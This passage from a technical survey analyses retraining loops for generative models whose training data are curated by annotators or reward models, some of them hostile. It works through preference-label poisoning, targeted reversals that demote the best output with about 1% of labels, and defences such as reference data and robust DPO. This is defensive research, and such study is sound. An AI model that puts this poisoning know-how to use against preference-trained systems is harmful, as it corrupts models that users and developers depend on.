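The loop is unstable under arbitrarily small changes, as they describe it, only if some outputs are arbitrarily close to the best one. If there are only a few outputs and one is clearly best, a small enough change has no effect. An image generator probably does have such near-ties, because it can vary a picture almost continuously.

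The flip makes the final output only slightly worse by users' own scores. If no reward changes by more than $\eta$, the final output's original reward is at most $2\eta$ below the best. The flip is also slow, since a gap of 0.01 takes hundreds of rounds to matter. Near-ties are more worrying if an attacker cares about a difference that users barely notice, such as a small logo in the corner of a picture. If users prefer the picture without the logo by only 0.01 and hostile annotators prefer the one with it by 1, a hostile share of 1.6% is enough to eliminate the clean picture when pools are very large.

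### A cap that holds for any annotators

Ferbach and colleagues prove that with enough reference data, the model never moves far from that data. They state the result for honest annotators, but the proof uses only one fact about the choices: the multiplier never exceeds the pool size $K$. This limit holds for all annotators, including hostile ones.

The argument goes round by round. Suppose that no output currently has more than $M$ times its reference probability. Curation multiplies this by at most $K$, so after the next round

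$$p_{\text{new}}(x)\;\le\;\bigl[\alpha+(1-\alpha)KM\bigr]\,p_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

The bracket is no larger than $M$ if

$$M=\frac{\alpha}{1-K(1-\alpha)}=\frac{1}{1-\lambda(K-1)},$$

where the second form uses Ferbach's notation, $\alpha=1/(1+\lambda)$. This only makes sense if the denominator is positive, which requires $\alpha>(K-1)/K$, or equivalently $\lambda<1/(K-1)$. A loop that starts from the reference distribution begins with a ratio of 1 for every output, so it stays below the cap forever.

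With pools of four and five sixths (about 83%) of the training data being reference data, $\lambda=0.2$ and the cap is 2.5. If 1% of the reference pictures contain a logo, at most 2.5% of the model's pictures ever will. This holds even if all the annotators are hostile, coordinate with each other, and change tactics every round.

The cap requires a lot of reference data: more than 50% for pairs, 75% for pools of four and 94% for pools of sixteen. Below these levels an attack can succeed quite suddenly. Suppose all annotators pick pictures with a logo whenever they see one, from pools of four, and 1% of the reference pictures have a logo. The final share $q$ of pictures with a logo then satisfies

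$$q=0.01\,\alpha+(1-\alpha)\bigl[1-(1-q)^4\bigr].$$

With 83% reference data, $q$ is 2.3%, just under the cap. With 50%, it is 46%.

A developer who is confident that most annotators are honest can use less reference data. Honest annotators pick the outputs users like least no more often than chance, so the honest multiplier for those outputs is at most 1. The combined multiplier is then at most $1-\varphi+\varphi K$, which is 1.6 for pools of four and a hostile share of 20%. With 1.6 in place of $K$, half reference data gives the same cap of 2.5. This cap applies only to the least-liked outputs, but those are often the ones a developer worries about.

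Any amount of reference data also sets a floor on each output's probability. After each round, every output has at least $\alpha$ times its reference probability, because the reference data alone supply that much. The genuine optimum therefore cannot vanish if the reference data contain it. In the earlier example where the average reward rose while the best output disappeared, that output started at 0.5%. If half the training data had come from the starting distribution, it would have settled at about 0.35%, a small share that honest annotators could increase if the attack stopped.

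The cap and the floor both depend on what the reference data contain. If saboteurs have placed their pictures in a supposedly trusted dataset, the cap allows the share of those pictures to grow too. And if the best output makes up 1% of the reference data, the cap of 2.5 limits it to 2.5% of the model's output, however much everybody likes it.

Developers who are short of human-made data can reuse the same real data as reference data in every round, or generate reference data from the initial model. But generated data only preserve the abilities the initial model already had, along with its faults.

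### How the loop forgets an attack

Zhao and colleagues prove a stronger result for the same range, $\alpha>(K-1)/K$. If annotators keep following the same rule, the loop converges to the same final model from any starting model.

Imagine two models that differ by a total variation distance $d$. One can draw an output from each in such a way that the two outputs are identical except with probability $d$. Two pools of $K$ outputs are then identical except with probability at most $Kd$. If the pools are identical, the same annotator makes the same pick from both, so curation multiplies the distance by at most $K$. Reference data are the same for both models, so mixing them in multiplies the distance by $1-\alpha$. Over a full round,

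$$d_{\text{new}}\le\rho\,d,\qquad \rho=K(1-\alpha).$$

If $\rho$ is below 1, the two models get closer in every round. This step requires only that the pick depend on the pool and some randomness, so it covers both the random, independent annotator errors that Zhao and colleagues assume and a fixed share of annotators with a fixed hostile reward.

With pools of four and 83% reference data, $\rho$ is two thirds. Suppose an attack stops after several years. The attacked model and the one that honest annotators would have produced both consist of at least five sixths reference data, so their shares of any kind of output can differ by at most 17 percentage points. After seven more rounds, they differ by less than one point. Without reference data, the model would have to recover from whatever state the attack left it in.

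The same reasoning limits the damage while an attack is under way. Replacing a share $\varphi$ of honest choices with hostile ones changes the picked outputs by a distance of at most $\varphi$, and hence the new model by at most $(1-\alpha)\varphi$. Earlier damage shrinks by the factor $\rho$ in each round, so the total never exceeds

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varphi}{1-\rho}.$$

With the same pools and reference share, attackers who make 20% of the choices can change the probability of any kind of output by at most 10 percentage points, even if they change their preferences from round to round.

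For small changes in reward, Zhao and colleagues bound the change in the model by $\eta\rho/(4(1-\rho))$, which is $\eta/2$ here. In the near-tie between A and B, changing both rewards by 0.01 therefore moves the model by at most half a percentage point at any time. Without reference data, the same change moved the final model by 100 percentage points.

The paper leaves open whether the loop converges when the pool size $K$ is finite and the reference share $\alpha$ is $(K-1)/K$ or lower. It sometimes doesn't converge when annotators have stable differences of taste. Suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank three outputs as PQR, QRP and RPQ, and always pick the one they rank higher from a pair. Then P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each time with two thirds of the picks. If the reference data contain the three outputs equally often, the model can only settle at an even mixture.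 Near that mixture, each round multiplies the model's distance from it by about $1.018\,(1-\alpha)$. With less than 1.8% reference data, the model spirals away and never settles, while with more it returns from nearby starting points. The theorem requires more than 50% here, so its threshold may be far higher than most loops need.

### Very large pools

For very large pools, Zhao and colleagues can write down the final model. If $Q(x)$ is the average of $e$ to the perceived reward, the final probabilities are

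$$p_*(x)=p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\frac{\alpha}{1-(1-\alpha)\,Q(x)/c},$$

with the constant $c$ chosen so that they add up to 1. Any positive share of reference data is enough, as long as those data give some probability to the outputs with the highest $Q$ and no $Q$ is arbitrarily close to zero. If the reference data contain too little close to the top, the formula needs a minimum share.

This result gives every output one fixed score, so it doesn't cover a group of hostile annotators with their own reward. Cover's investment algorithm fills the gap. In that analogy, each item of reference data is a trading day on which one stock pays out and all the others become worthless. An investor who faces such days has to hold some of everything. In symbols, the loop now climbs

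$$(1-\alpha)\,F(p)+\alpha\sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x)\log p(x),$$

where $F$ is the weighted sum of logarithms from the loop without reference data. If there are finitely many outputs and the reference data contain all of them, this function has exactly one maximum. With fixed groups of annotators, any positive reference share therefore leads to one final model from every start that includes all the outputs.

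So under the finite-pool theorem, the required share of trusted data approaches 100% as the pools grow, while under the large-pool formula almost none is required. Zhao and colleagues list this discrepancy as an open question. It arises partly because the finite-pool theorem has to cover annotators who pick a rare output from every pool that contains it, which multiplies its probability by nearly $K$. The large-pool formula assumes rewards within a limited range. If an annotator's highest and lowest rewards differ by $R$, the multiplier can't exceed $e^R$, however large the pool.

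A fixed reference is less clearly beneficial when users' preferences change. Wei and colleagues prove that mixing in reference data still removes the dependence on the starting model when preferences shift along with the model, though the process is somewhat less stable than with fixed preferences.

### What the protection costs

This example has two outputs, with $e^r=2$ and $e^r=1$, very large pools, and hostile annotators whose preferences are exactly reversed. The reference data contain both outputs equally often. The table shows the better output's final share for different amounts of reference data.

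| Hostile share of choices | No reference data | 10% | 50% | 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 91% | 64% | 53% |
| 20% | 100% | 83% | 59% | 52% |
| 40% | 80% | 64% | 53% | 51% |
| 60% | 20% | 36% | 47% | 49% |
| 90% | 0% | 12% | 39% | 47% |

Each entry with reference data is a solution of the update equation at the point where retraining no longer changes the model. For example, with half reference data and no hostile annotators, the better output's share $p$ satisfies $p=0.25+p/(1+p)$, which gives 64%.

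When 90% of choices are hostile, the better output disappears without reference data but keeps a 39% share if half the training data is reference data. When only 20% of choices are hostile, the same mix reduces the better output's share from 100% to 59%. In this example, adding reference data raises that share only if more than half of the choices are hostile.

With honest annotators, the loop still improves on the reference data. Zhao and colleagues prove that with very large pools, the average of $e^r$ eventually exceeds its reference average by at least $(1-\alpha)$ times its reference variance, divided by its highest value. When half the data is reference data, this guaranteed gain is 0.06, and the actual gain is 0.14, from 1.5 to 1.64. Without reference data, the average would rise to 2.

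The final model can also be worse than the reference data. With 90% hostile choices and half reference data, the average of $e^r$ falls from 1.5 to 1.39. More reference data would reduce this loss but not turn it into a gain, because the annotators determine whether the model ends up better or worse than the reference data. With two outputs and very large pools, the better output ends above its reference share exactly when its multiplier is above 1 at the reference mixture, and $\alpha$ doesn't affect that multiplier.

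The quality of the reference data can matter more than the amount. If the better output makes up 90% of the reference data instead of 50%, a model trained on half reference data ends up producing the better output 92% of the time with 20% hostile choices and 78% of the time with 90% hostile choices. The model is well protected against a hostile majority, but it has a harder time beating the reference data. It ends up worse than the reference data once more than 37% of choices are hostile, compared with 50% when the better output makes up only half of the reference data.

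### A bound that changes when the choices do not

Wei and Zhang ask whether real data can defend the loop against an attack. Their answer rests on a lower bound, Lemma 3.4, for a loop that starts from the reference data and has a constant hostile share:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^r]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^r]+\varphi\,(1+\lambda)\left(1-\Bigl(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\Bigr)^{t}\right)C_{\min}.$$

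Here $C_{\min}$ is the smallest covariance of $e^r$ and $e^s$ in any round so far. They conclude that the model stays better than the real data if the covariance is always positive, but that real data are not a sufficient defence if it can be negative.

The bound does not always hold, because adding a constant to every value of $s$ changes the covariance but not anyone's choices. In the two-output example with half reference data and 90% hostile choices, the covariance is lowest at the even starting mixture, where it is $1-1.5\times0.75=-0.125$. The bound therefore says that the final average of $e^r$ is at least $1.5-0.9\times2\times0.125=1.5-0.225=1.275$, which is true because the actual value is 1.39. Subtracting 3 from every hostile reward leaves the actual value at 1.39 but shrinks the covariance to a twentieth of its size. The bound then rises to $1.5-0.225/20\approx1.49$, which is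 higher than the actual value.

When the covariance is positive, the bound can exceed the highest possible average. Suppose the "hostile" annotators have exactly the same preferences as users, but with 3 added to every reward. If they make 20% of the choices and half the data are reference data, the bound puts the final average of $e^r$ above 3, even though no output has an $e^r$ above 2.

The error comes from an auxiliary lemma. In its proof, Wei and Zhang correctly derive the average of $e^r e^s$ divided by the average of $e^s$. When they rewrite this as a covariance plus the average of $e^r$, they forget to divide the covariance by the average of $e^s$.

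A second slip is in the sum over rounds. The powers of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ from the first to the $t$-th add up to $\lambda$ times the large bracket, not $1+\lambda$ times it. For example, when $\lambda=0$, the model trains only on reference data and must match them exactly, but the printed bound still adds $\varphi\,C_{\min}$.

To correct the bound for very large pools, let $g$ be the change in the average of $e^r$ that curation alone would cause in a given round. This is the exact one-round change given earlier for the loop without reference data, a variance term plus a covariance term, with the covariance divided by $\mathbb{E}_p[e^s]$.

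If $D$ is the model's current lead over the reference average, the lead after the next round is $(1-\alpha)(D+g)$. Starting from zero and using the smallest $g$ in any round so far gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}[e^r]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^r]+\lambda\left(1-\Bigl(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\Bigr)^{t}\right)g_{\min}.$$

The closest correct version of Lemma 3.4 omits the variance term, which is never negative. For small pools, the same recursion works if $g$ is the exact change computed from the two groups' multipliers.

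Once the model has settled, the bound becomes an equality and the lead is $\lambda g$, so mixing in reference data limits the build-up to $\lambda$ rounds' worth of curation. When half the data is reference data, $\lambda$ is 1. In the example with 90% hostile choices, one more round of curation alone would lower the settled model's average by 0.115, and that average is already 0.115 below the reference average. With 83% reference data, only a fifth of a round's effect builds up, whether that effect is good or bad.

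Wei and Zhang's main conclusion still holds after the correction. With very large pools, a covariance that is positive in every round keeps the model at least as good as the reference data. A negative covariance can make the model worse than the reference data, but their lower bound doesn't show this, because a low lower bound doesn't imply a low value.

### Mixing real images into an attacked loop

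Wei and Zhang also tested the defence on CIFAR-10. Their simulated users prefer the ten classes in a fixed order, with airplanes first and trucks last. In each round, the model generates 50,000 images and selection keeps half. The attack flips 20% of the preference labels, chosen to do the most damage. Without real images, the attacked model came to produce mostly the three classes users like least.

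When Wei and Zhang mixed the attacked selection with real images in different proportions, the class shares moved towards those of the real data, in which all ten classes are equally common, rather than towards airplanes. A similar test on artificial two-dimensional points, with half the labels flipped, had the same outcome even with a large amount of real data. They conclude that adding a limited amount of real data does not defend against the attack.

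Whether that counts as failure depends on the standard. The real images did stop the least-liked classes from taking over, as expected from the floor and the cap. They didn't restore full convergence to airplanes, but no loop with a fixed share of real data could have done that, even with honest annotators. The class shares also stayed roughly even in Ferbach and colleagues' run with honest choices and two thirds real images, but that run rewarded the classifier's confidence rather than a particular class, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Repeating Wei and Zhang's mixtures with honest labels would be a better comparison, because it would show how much the real data limited convergence and how much harm the attack did.

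The 20% in this experiment also differs from the hostile share discussed so far. The labels shaped the training set indirectly, by training a reward model that selected the images, so a minority of flipped labels could affect every selection.

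## When a reward model trained on the labels does the choosing

In their experiments, Wei and Zhang used a reward model to select the training data. This is convenient for a developer because a reward model can score every output, while people can label only a limited number of pairs. But a bad label in the reward model's training data changes the scores used for every selection, whereas a bad pick by an annotator who chooses outputs directly adds only one bad output to the training set.

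When a reward model chooses, all selections follow a single learned reward, as if one group of annotators with that reward had made them, so the corrupted share φ has no direct counterpart. If the learned reward stays the same from round to round, the theorem of Ferbach and colleagues applies to it, and the model converges to whatever that reward ranks highest. If that is the genuine optimum, bad labels affect only the speed of convergence; otherwise, the genuine optimum disappears from the model's outputs.

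### Reversals spread at random

Suppose users' reward for one output is 1 higher than for another, so they prefer it 73% of the time. If a random share $m$ of the labels is reversed, the better output wins a fraction $m+(1-2m)\times0.73$ of the recorded comparisons. A reward model that fits the Bradley–Terry rule to these labels learns a reward gap equal to the logarithm of the resulting odds. With 20% of labels reversed, the better output wins 64% of comparisons and the learned gap is 0.57. With 40% reversed, it wins 55% and the gap is 0.19.

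The reward model still ranks the outputs correctly as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. With very large pools, the worse output's share shrinks a thousandfold in 7 rounds if the labels are clean, about 12 if 20% are wrong, and about 37 if 40% are wrong. If the platform keeps only the highest-scoring output in each pool, these errors don't slow the process.

Hostile annotators with exactly reversed preferences have the same effect, as long as they label random pairs. The table shows the better output's final share when a reward model chooses and when the same annotators choose directly, both for very large pools.

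| Hostile share | Learned gap | Final share, reward model | Final share, direct picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.57 | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 0.37 | 100% | 93% |
| 40% | 0.19 | 100% | 72% |
| 60% | −0.19 | 0% | 28% |

A reward model therefore protects better against a scattered minority, but it does not protect against a majority. It also removes the tastes of a sincere minority that large pools would have kept.

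With more than two outputs, random label reversals don't change the ranking if annotators compare every pair equally often. The fitted scores then rank outputs by their number of wins, and the reversals move each output's number of wins towards the average by the same proportion.

Label noise can change the order in which the reward model ranks outputs if annotators never compare some pairs. Suppose outputs A, B, C and D have rewards 3, 2.9, 1.4 and 0, and annotators only compare A with D, B with C, and C with D. With 20% of labels reversed, A's learned lead over D shrinks from 3 to 1.22. B's lead over D shrinks less, from 2.9 to 1.56, because it is the sum of two smaller gaps, B over C and C over D, and noise shrinks large gaps proportionally more. The reward model now ranks B above A, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't correct the order.

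### Reversals aimed at one output

Now suppose an attacker can choose which labels to reverse. Ten equally common outputs form 45 distinct pairs, and the best output is in nine of them, or 20%. If the attacker reverses those labels, the best output loses every comparison and the reward model ranks it last. With 100 outputs, 2% of the labels would be enough.

Randomly reversing 20% of the labels has a far smaller effect. If the labels are otherwise always correct, the best output still wins an average of 7.2 of its nine comparisons (80%), and the runner-up wins an average of 6.6.

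An attacker needs fewer labels to move the best output out of first place than to force it into last place. Just over half of the comparisons between the best output and the runner-up are enough, which is a little over 1% of all labels. With the learned reward fixed, the loop would then converge to the runner-up. Whether that matters depends on how much users care about the difference between the two outputs.

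No statistical method can undo the 20% reversal from the labels alone, because honest annotators would have produced exactly the same labels if they liked that output least.

Much of this damage would occur even without a reward model, though, because it comes from the aim. When each output has its own score, a maximum-likelihood fit reproduces each output's total recorded wins. If a platform refits the scores every round on pairs from the current model, then selects from fresh pairs by the Bradley–Terry rule, each output enters the training set exactly as often as if the labelled winners had been added directly.

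The reward model starts to amplify bad labels when the platform selects more sharply than annotators do, for example by using larger pools or keeping only the top scores. Reusing the same scores for many rounds also makes an early error permanent. There may also be far fewer labels than selections. If 1,000 labels determine the choice of 25,000 images, an attacker needs to reverse 200 labels rather than make 5,000 bad picks.

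A saboteur who picks directly on a public site would also find it harder to target particular outputs. The platform decides which pools each person sees, so saboteurs who make 20% of the picks will see only about a fifth of the pools that contain the best output.

A targeted attack on the labels gets easier as the model improves, if the labels come only from the model's current output. When the best output makes up 90% of what the model produces, only 18% of random pairs compare it with a different output. Reversing a little over half of those labels, about 9% of the total, makes the best output look worse than the others. When the best output makes up 99%, reversing about 1% of all labels is enough.

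### What Wei and Zhang's runs tested

Wei and Zhang used a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, in their CIFAR-10 runs. They repeated the attack on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, again reversing 20% of the labels. The reward ranged from 10 for airplanes down to 1 for trucks on CIFAR-10, and from 100 down to 1 in alphabetical order of class on CIFAR-100.

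Algorithm 2, the pseudocode for the experiments, trains one reward model on the clean labels and another on the altered ones, then uses one of them to select all the images in a run. The paper's theory instead mixes malicious and ordinary choices. The 20% is therefore the share of labels that may be altered, while φ is 0 in the clean runs and 1 in the attacked runs, where the altered reward model serves as the hostile reward. Wei and Zhang describe the falling rewards as consistent with their covariance lemma, but these runs don't directly test its prediction for two groups choosing side by side.

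The CIFAR-10 model produced more and more airplanes when trained with clean labels, but with targeted reversals the average reward fell throughout as horses, ships and trucks came to dominate the output. On CIFAR-100, the attack shifted the output towards the 40 least-liked classes. The images stayed recognisable and their quality didn't drop much, so a platform that only monitors image quality could miss such an attack.

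Randomly reversing 20% of the labels gave different results in each of three runs. In one, the average reward rose slightly and then fluctuated, and the model still made a fair number of airplanes and cars. In another, the reward kept rising in the later rounds. In the third, it gradually fell.

With unlimited labels and even comparisons, the order should have survived every time. A likely reason it didn't is that each round's reward model learns from a limited number of labels on the current model's images, and an unlucky error in one round changes which images annotators compare in the next. The reassuring calculation for random reversals therefore depends on having enough labels, and Wei and Zhang don't say how many they used per round.

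After a single round, the average reward was 6.36 with clean labels and between 5.47 and 5.65 under five versions of the targeted attack. An even mix of the ten classes would average 5.5. If the first model produced the classes about equally often, the attacks roughly cancelled the first round's improvement, and the main decline came in later rounds.

That is about the effect one would expect from reversing 20% of the labels without any amplification. If the better image from every random pair went into the training set, the average would be 7.15. Reversing the most damaging 20% of those picks would lower it to 5.75, which is still above 5.5, so that alone would not drive the model all the way to trucks. Reversing the same share may have had a larger effect once the classes were uneven, but the reward model probably amplified the bad labels as well. These two effects are hard to separate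 because Algorithm 2 doesn't specify how the scores determine which images to keep.

The clean result of 6.36 is also well below 7.15. Either the learned reward was imprecise or the retrained generator only partly followed its new training data. Each problem would make a real loop slower than the idealised one.

Keeping a reward model's design secret seems to offer little protection. The attack worked almost as well when the two platforms used different reward-model architectures (5.65) as when they used the same one (5.60). Each version has only one value and no measure of spread, so these figures can't show which version is most effective.

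### Guarantees for learning from corrupted labels

Most other work on corrupted preference labels considers a single round of training. Wei and Zhang describe the closest earlier attack study, *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), as covering a static setting in which the attacker reverses labels to promote or demote particular outputs. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) examines language models trained with a reward model, where the attacker adds new comparisons. The language model is also fine-tuned on the preferred replies in the same data, so the poisoned data affect it both directly and through the reward model. The attack was less effective when fine-tuning and reward model training used separate data.

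Other papers prove limits on the harm:

- Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance reverses each label with a known probability below one half.
- Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let an attacker inspect the data and rewrite any comparisons up to a fixed share, including the descriptions of the outputs.
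- Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, consider a system that learns while it runs. The attacker sees each pair and the true answer before deciding whether to reverse it.
- Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, protect one fixed dataset against a limited number of chosen reversals.

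None of these covers repeated retraining on a model's own outputs. Their main results also assume that a weighted sum of $d$ known features determines the reward or the model's preferences. In the table, $m$ is the corrupted share of labels, $C$ the number of reversed labels, $n$ the size of the dataset and $T$ the number of comparisons in a running system. The bounds leave out constants, some of which are large.

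| Source | Bound | What the comparisons must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Lost reward of $\sqrt{d/n}\,/(1-2m)$ | Every feature direction |
| Mandal and colleagues | Lost reward of about $m$ | Every feature direction |
| Mandal and colleagues | Lost reward of $\sqrt m$ or $m^{1/4}$, under two weaker assumptions | Roughly, the features of good behaviour |
| Di and colleagues | Total lost reward of $d\sqrt T+dC$ | Nothing in advance, because the system chooses its own comparisons |
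| Yang and colleagues | Distance from the cleanly trained model, growing with $C/n$ | Every feature direction used in training, after the defence removes or downweights some comparisons |

**Random reversals.** Chowdhury and colleagues work with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but their correction also applies to reward models. Let $\ell(x\succ y)$ be the usual loss for a label that puts $x$ above $y$. They replace it with

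$$\frac{(1-m)\,\ell(x\succ y)-m\,\ell(y\succ x)}{1-2m}.$$

Averaged over the random reversals, this equals the loss on the clean label. With enough data, the learned gap of 0.57 goes back to 1, and A returns to first place in the example where some pairs were never compared. This requires $1/(1-2m)^2$ times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many when 20% are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are.

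In a test of the correction, a model had to write positive film reviews, and a separate classifier scored the results from 0 to 1. With 40% of labels reversed, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and the corrected version scored 0.99, the same as with clean labels. When a reward model was trained first, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

The guarantee weakens if the data cover the features poorly. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) gives the rate for Chowdhury and colleagues' method as $1/n^{1/4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data rather than four times as much.

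The correction can make a targeted attack worse. Suppose an attacker reverses all the labels between two outputs whose true gap is 1, so that the learned gap is −1. A developer who knows that 20% of all labels are wrong, and assumes they were reversed by chance, would change the learned gap to −2.0, which is even further from the true one. If no labels were wrong, correcting for 20% would give a gap of 2.0 instead of 1, but the outputs would stay in the right order.

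**Any corrupted share.** Mandal and colleagues fit the reward to the share $1-m$ of comparisons that it explains best and ignore the rest. This works if the corrupted labels contradict the others. In the ten-output example they don't, because after the attack all the labels fit a ranking that puts the best output last.

The theorem's coverage condition excludes this case. It requires that the variation between compared outputs, measured along the feature direction where they differ least, be at least five times the corrupted share. With ten equally common outputs and one feature for each, this variation is about 0.2, ignoring the direction that adds the same constant to every reward. The theorem therefore allows at most about 4% corruption, a fifth of what an attacker needs to rank the best output last.

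An attacker can still change what ranks first with a little over 1% of the labels. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits how much reward users lose but doesn't guarantee that the ranking stays the same.

As the corrupted share falls, the bounds that rest on weaker coverage assumptions shrink much more slowly. If a platform cuts that share to 1/16 of its original value, the three bounds fall to roughly 1/16, 1/4 and 1/2 of their original values.

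Di and colleagues study dueling bandits, systems that repeatedly show two options and learn from which one wins, when a total of $C$ labels are reversed. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which it is still very uncertain, since a false label there would do the most damage. They prove that no algorithm can do better in general than $d\sqrt T+dC$, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on how decisive the comparisons are.

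This bound depends on the number of reversals rather than their share. In a million comparisons, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000, so 1,000 reversals, or 0.1% of the labels, at most double the bound. If the attacker reverses a fixed 20%, the bound grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound on loss per comparison never shrinks. The designer also has to set in advance how many reversals to tolerate. If the attacker exceeds that number, the guarantee no longer holds and the loss per comparison may never shrink.

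When attackers choose which labels to reverse in a fixed dataset, more data raises the number they have to reverse, but doesn't necessarily protect against attackers who can reverse a fixed share of the labels. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), reversing one label shifts the slope of the DPO loss by a limited amount that doesn't depend on the model's current parameters. To make training stop at a chosen target, the shifts have to cancel the slope that the clean data produce there. That slope is a sum over all labels, so the number of reversals needed for a given target normally grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

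Attackers who can only add comparisons need a similar amount of effort. This result comes from *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), according to the same paper.

In their paper on defence, Yang and colleagues remove or give less weight to the $C$ comparisons whose reversal would move the model most, without trying to work out which labels are false. They tested this on 160,000 training comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset with 30% of the labels reversed, and measured the KL divergence from a model trained on clean labels.

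When the attack hit exactly the comparisons that the rule removes, removal cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. The benefit was much smaller against an attack aimed at a particular target model, where adding removal to a penalty for moving away from the starting model cut the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118. At smaller attack budgets, the defence can do more harm than the attack, because it also discards good labels.

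The rule would not help in the ten-output example. If each output has its own feature, all pairs are equally far apart, so no comparison stands out as more dangerous than another.

### From one training run to many rounds

A guarantee for a single training run can still be useful in a retraining loop. Suppose that in every round the learned reward is within $\eta$ of the genuine reward for every output, apart from a constant that doesn't affect choices. If an output's genuine reward is more than $2\eta$ below the optimum's, the learned reward still ranks it below the optimum, by at least the excess over $2\eta$. With very large pools, its log-odds against the optimum fall by at least that excess in each round, so its probability tends to zero.

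The loop may therefore settle on the wrong output, but users lose at most $2\eta$, no matter how many rounds it runs. This holds even if the platform trains a new reward model each round and an attacker changes the errors between rounds. Some of the papers above provide such an $\eta$. If the features have length at most 1, an error of size $\eta$ in their weights changes any score by at most $\eta$.

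Keeping $\eta$ small is difficult because the loop gradually destroys the coverage that the guarantees rely on. As the model concentrates on a few outputs, random pairs drawn from it rarely include any others. Suppose the share of one of the ten outputs falls from 10% to 0.1%. The error bound of Chowdhury and colleagues grows at least nine- or tenfold for the same number of labels, and the corrupted share that Mandal and colleagues can tolerate falls from about 4% to about 0.04%.

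This does no harm if the rare output is bad, but if it is the true optimum, which may well start out rare, a few false labels could keep it from ever becoming more common.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated rounds of retraining in which a verifier filters the model's output. Filtering improves the model at first by reducing random variation. In the long run, the model converges to what the paper calls the verifier's "knowledge center", so a biased verifier leads it away from the truth. A reward model trained on corrupted labels is such a verifier, so early gains are not evidence that its labels are sound.

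A platform can maintain coverage by showing annotators outputs that the current model rarely produces. Di and colleagues' system does something similar by favouring pairs for which the preferred output is still uncertain. A cheaper option is to keep the labels from earlier rounds and train each new reward model on all of them, because the first rounds include outputs that have almost disappeared from later ones. But old labels help only if users' preferences haven't changed since.

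## Preferences that change, several curators and several models

Users' preferences change, partly because of what generative models show them, but the guarantees so far assume a fixed genuine reward. They also assume that one model trains only on its own outputs, which people filter once per round. Dropping any of these assumptions changes how much corruption the retraining loop can withstand, sometimes increasing it.

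### Two filters in a row

On many platforms, the model's owner decides what the model learns from, and the public then decides which of its outputs spread. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) treats these as two filters. In each round, the owner picks outputs using a reward $r_O$, and the model trains on those picks. The public then picks from the new model's outputs using its own reward $r_P$, and its picks join the data the owner picks from in the next round.

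The researchers describe three outcomes, which depend on the outputs that each side rates highest:

- If both sides have the same favourites, the model converges to those and loses everything else (consensus collapse).
- If their favourites overlap, only the shared ones survive (compromise on shared optima).
- If they have no favourite in common, only the owner's favourites survive, and among those the ones the public likes best (asymmetric refinement).

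All three follow from one rule: maximise the owner's reward and let the public break ties. But the third outcome is doubtful. With very large pools, each filter multiplies an output's probability by $e$ to its reward and rescales. If the public's picks really do feed the next round, the two filters together give

$$p_t(x)\;\propto\;p_0(x)\,e^{t\,(r_O(x)+r_P(x))},$$

so the model converges to the outputs with the highest *sum* of rewards. A shared favourite always has the highest sum, which confirms the first two outcomes. Without one, the owner can lose. Suppose the owner gives output A a reward of 1 and output B a reward of 0.8, while the public gives A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1. B's odds then more than double every round until A is gone, although A is the owner's favourite. The order of the filters makes no difference to the winner.

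The experiments don't settle this. In one, the owner and the public each had a circle in the plane, with a reward of 1 for points inside it and less for points outside, and the two circles didn't touch. The points ended up in the owner's circle, on the side facing the public's. However, the two rewards have the same sum at the point of each circle nearest the other, so the sum rule predicts a tie. The owner's filter was stricter, keeping 100 of at least 1,000 points while the public kept 50 of 200, and that may have broken the tie.

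In the other experiment, the language model GPT-2 wrote short texts. The public wanted five or six words and the owner wanted fewer, and the texts settled at around four. The paper gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. Four words is the predicted outcome if the range was three to four, but if it was one to three, four words would be a compromise that the theorem rules out.

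Falahati and colleagues also argue, in an impossibility theorem, that if the two sides have different favourites, no loop based on Bradley–Terry choices can simultaneously keep some of each side's favourites, treat both sides equally and reach the same result from every starting model. For example, with two filters in a row and very large pools, both sides' favourites survive only if their sums are equal, and their proportions then depend on the starting model.

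This isn't true of every such loop. When two groups with exactly reversed preferences each make half the choices in a single stage, the earlier large-pool formula gives an even mixture from any starting mix that includes both outputs, and swapping the groups changes nothing. One group's support can be enough in a single stage, whereas an output has to pass both of two successive filters.

An honest second filter therefore protects well against hostile annotators. Suppose users prefer A to B by 1, the owner filters by the same genuine reward, and a share $\varphi$ of the public's choices comes from people with exactly reversed preferences. With very large pools, the owner's filter multiplies A's odds by 2.72, and the hostile choices can at most undo that. A takes over at any hostile share below 100%, compared with a limit of 27% when the public's picks are the only filter. If hostile annotators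 never pick A when they see B, the model settles at 90% A when 20% of the public's choices are hostile and at 66% when half are. Without the owner's filter, it settles at 68% and 21%.

This only works if the attack doesn't affect the owner's filter. An owner who filters with a reward model trained on the public's clicks may apply the same corruption twice.

### Models that train on each other's outputs

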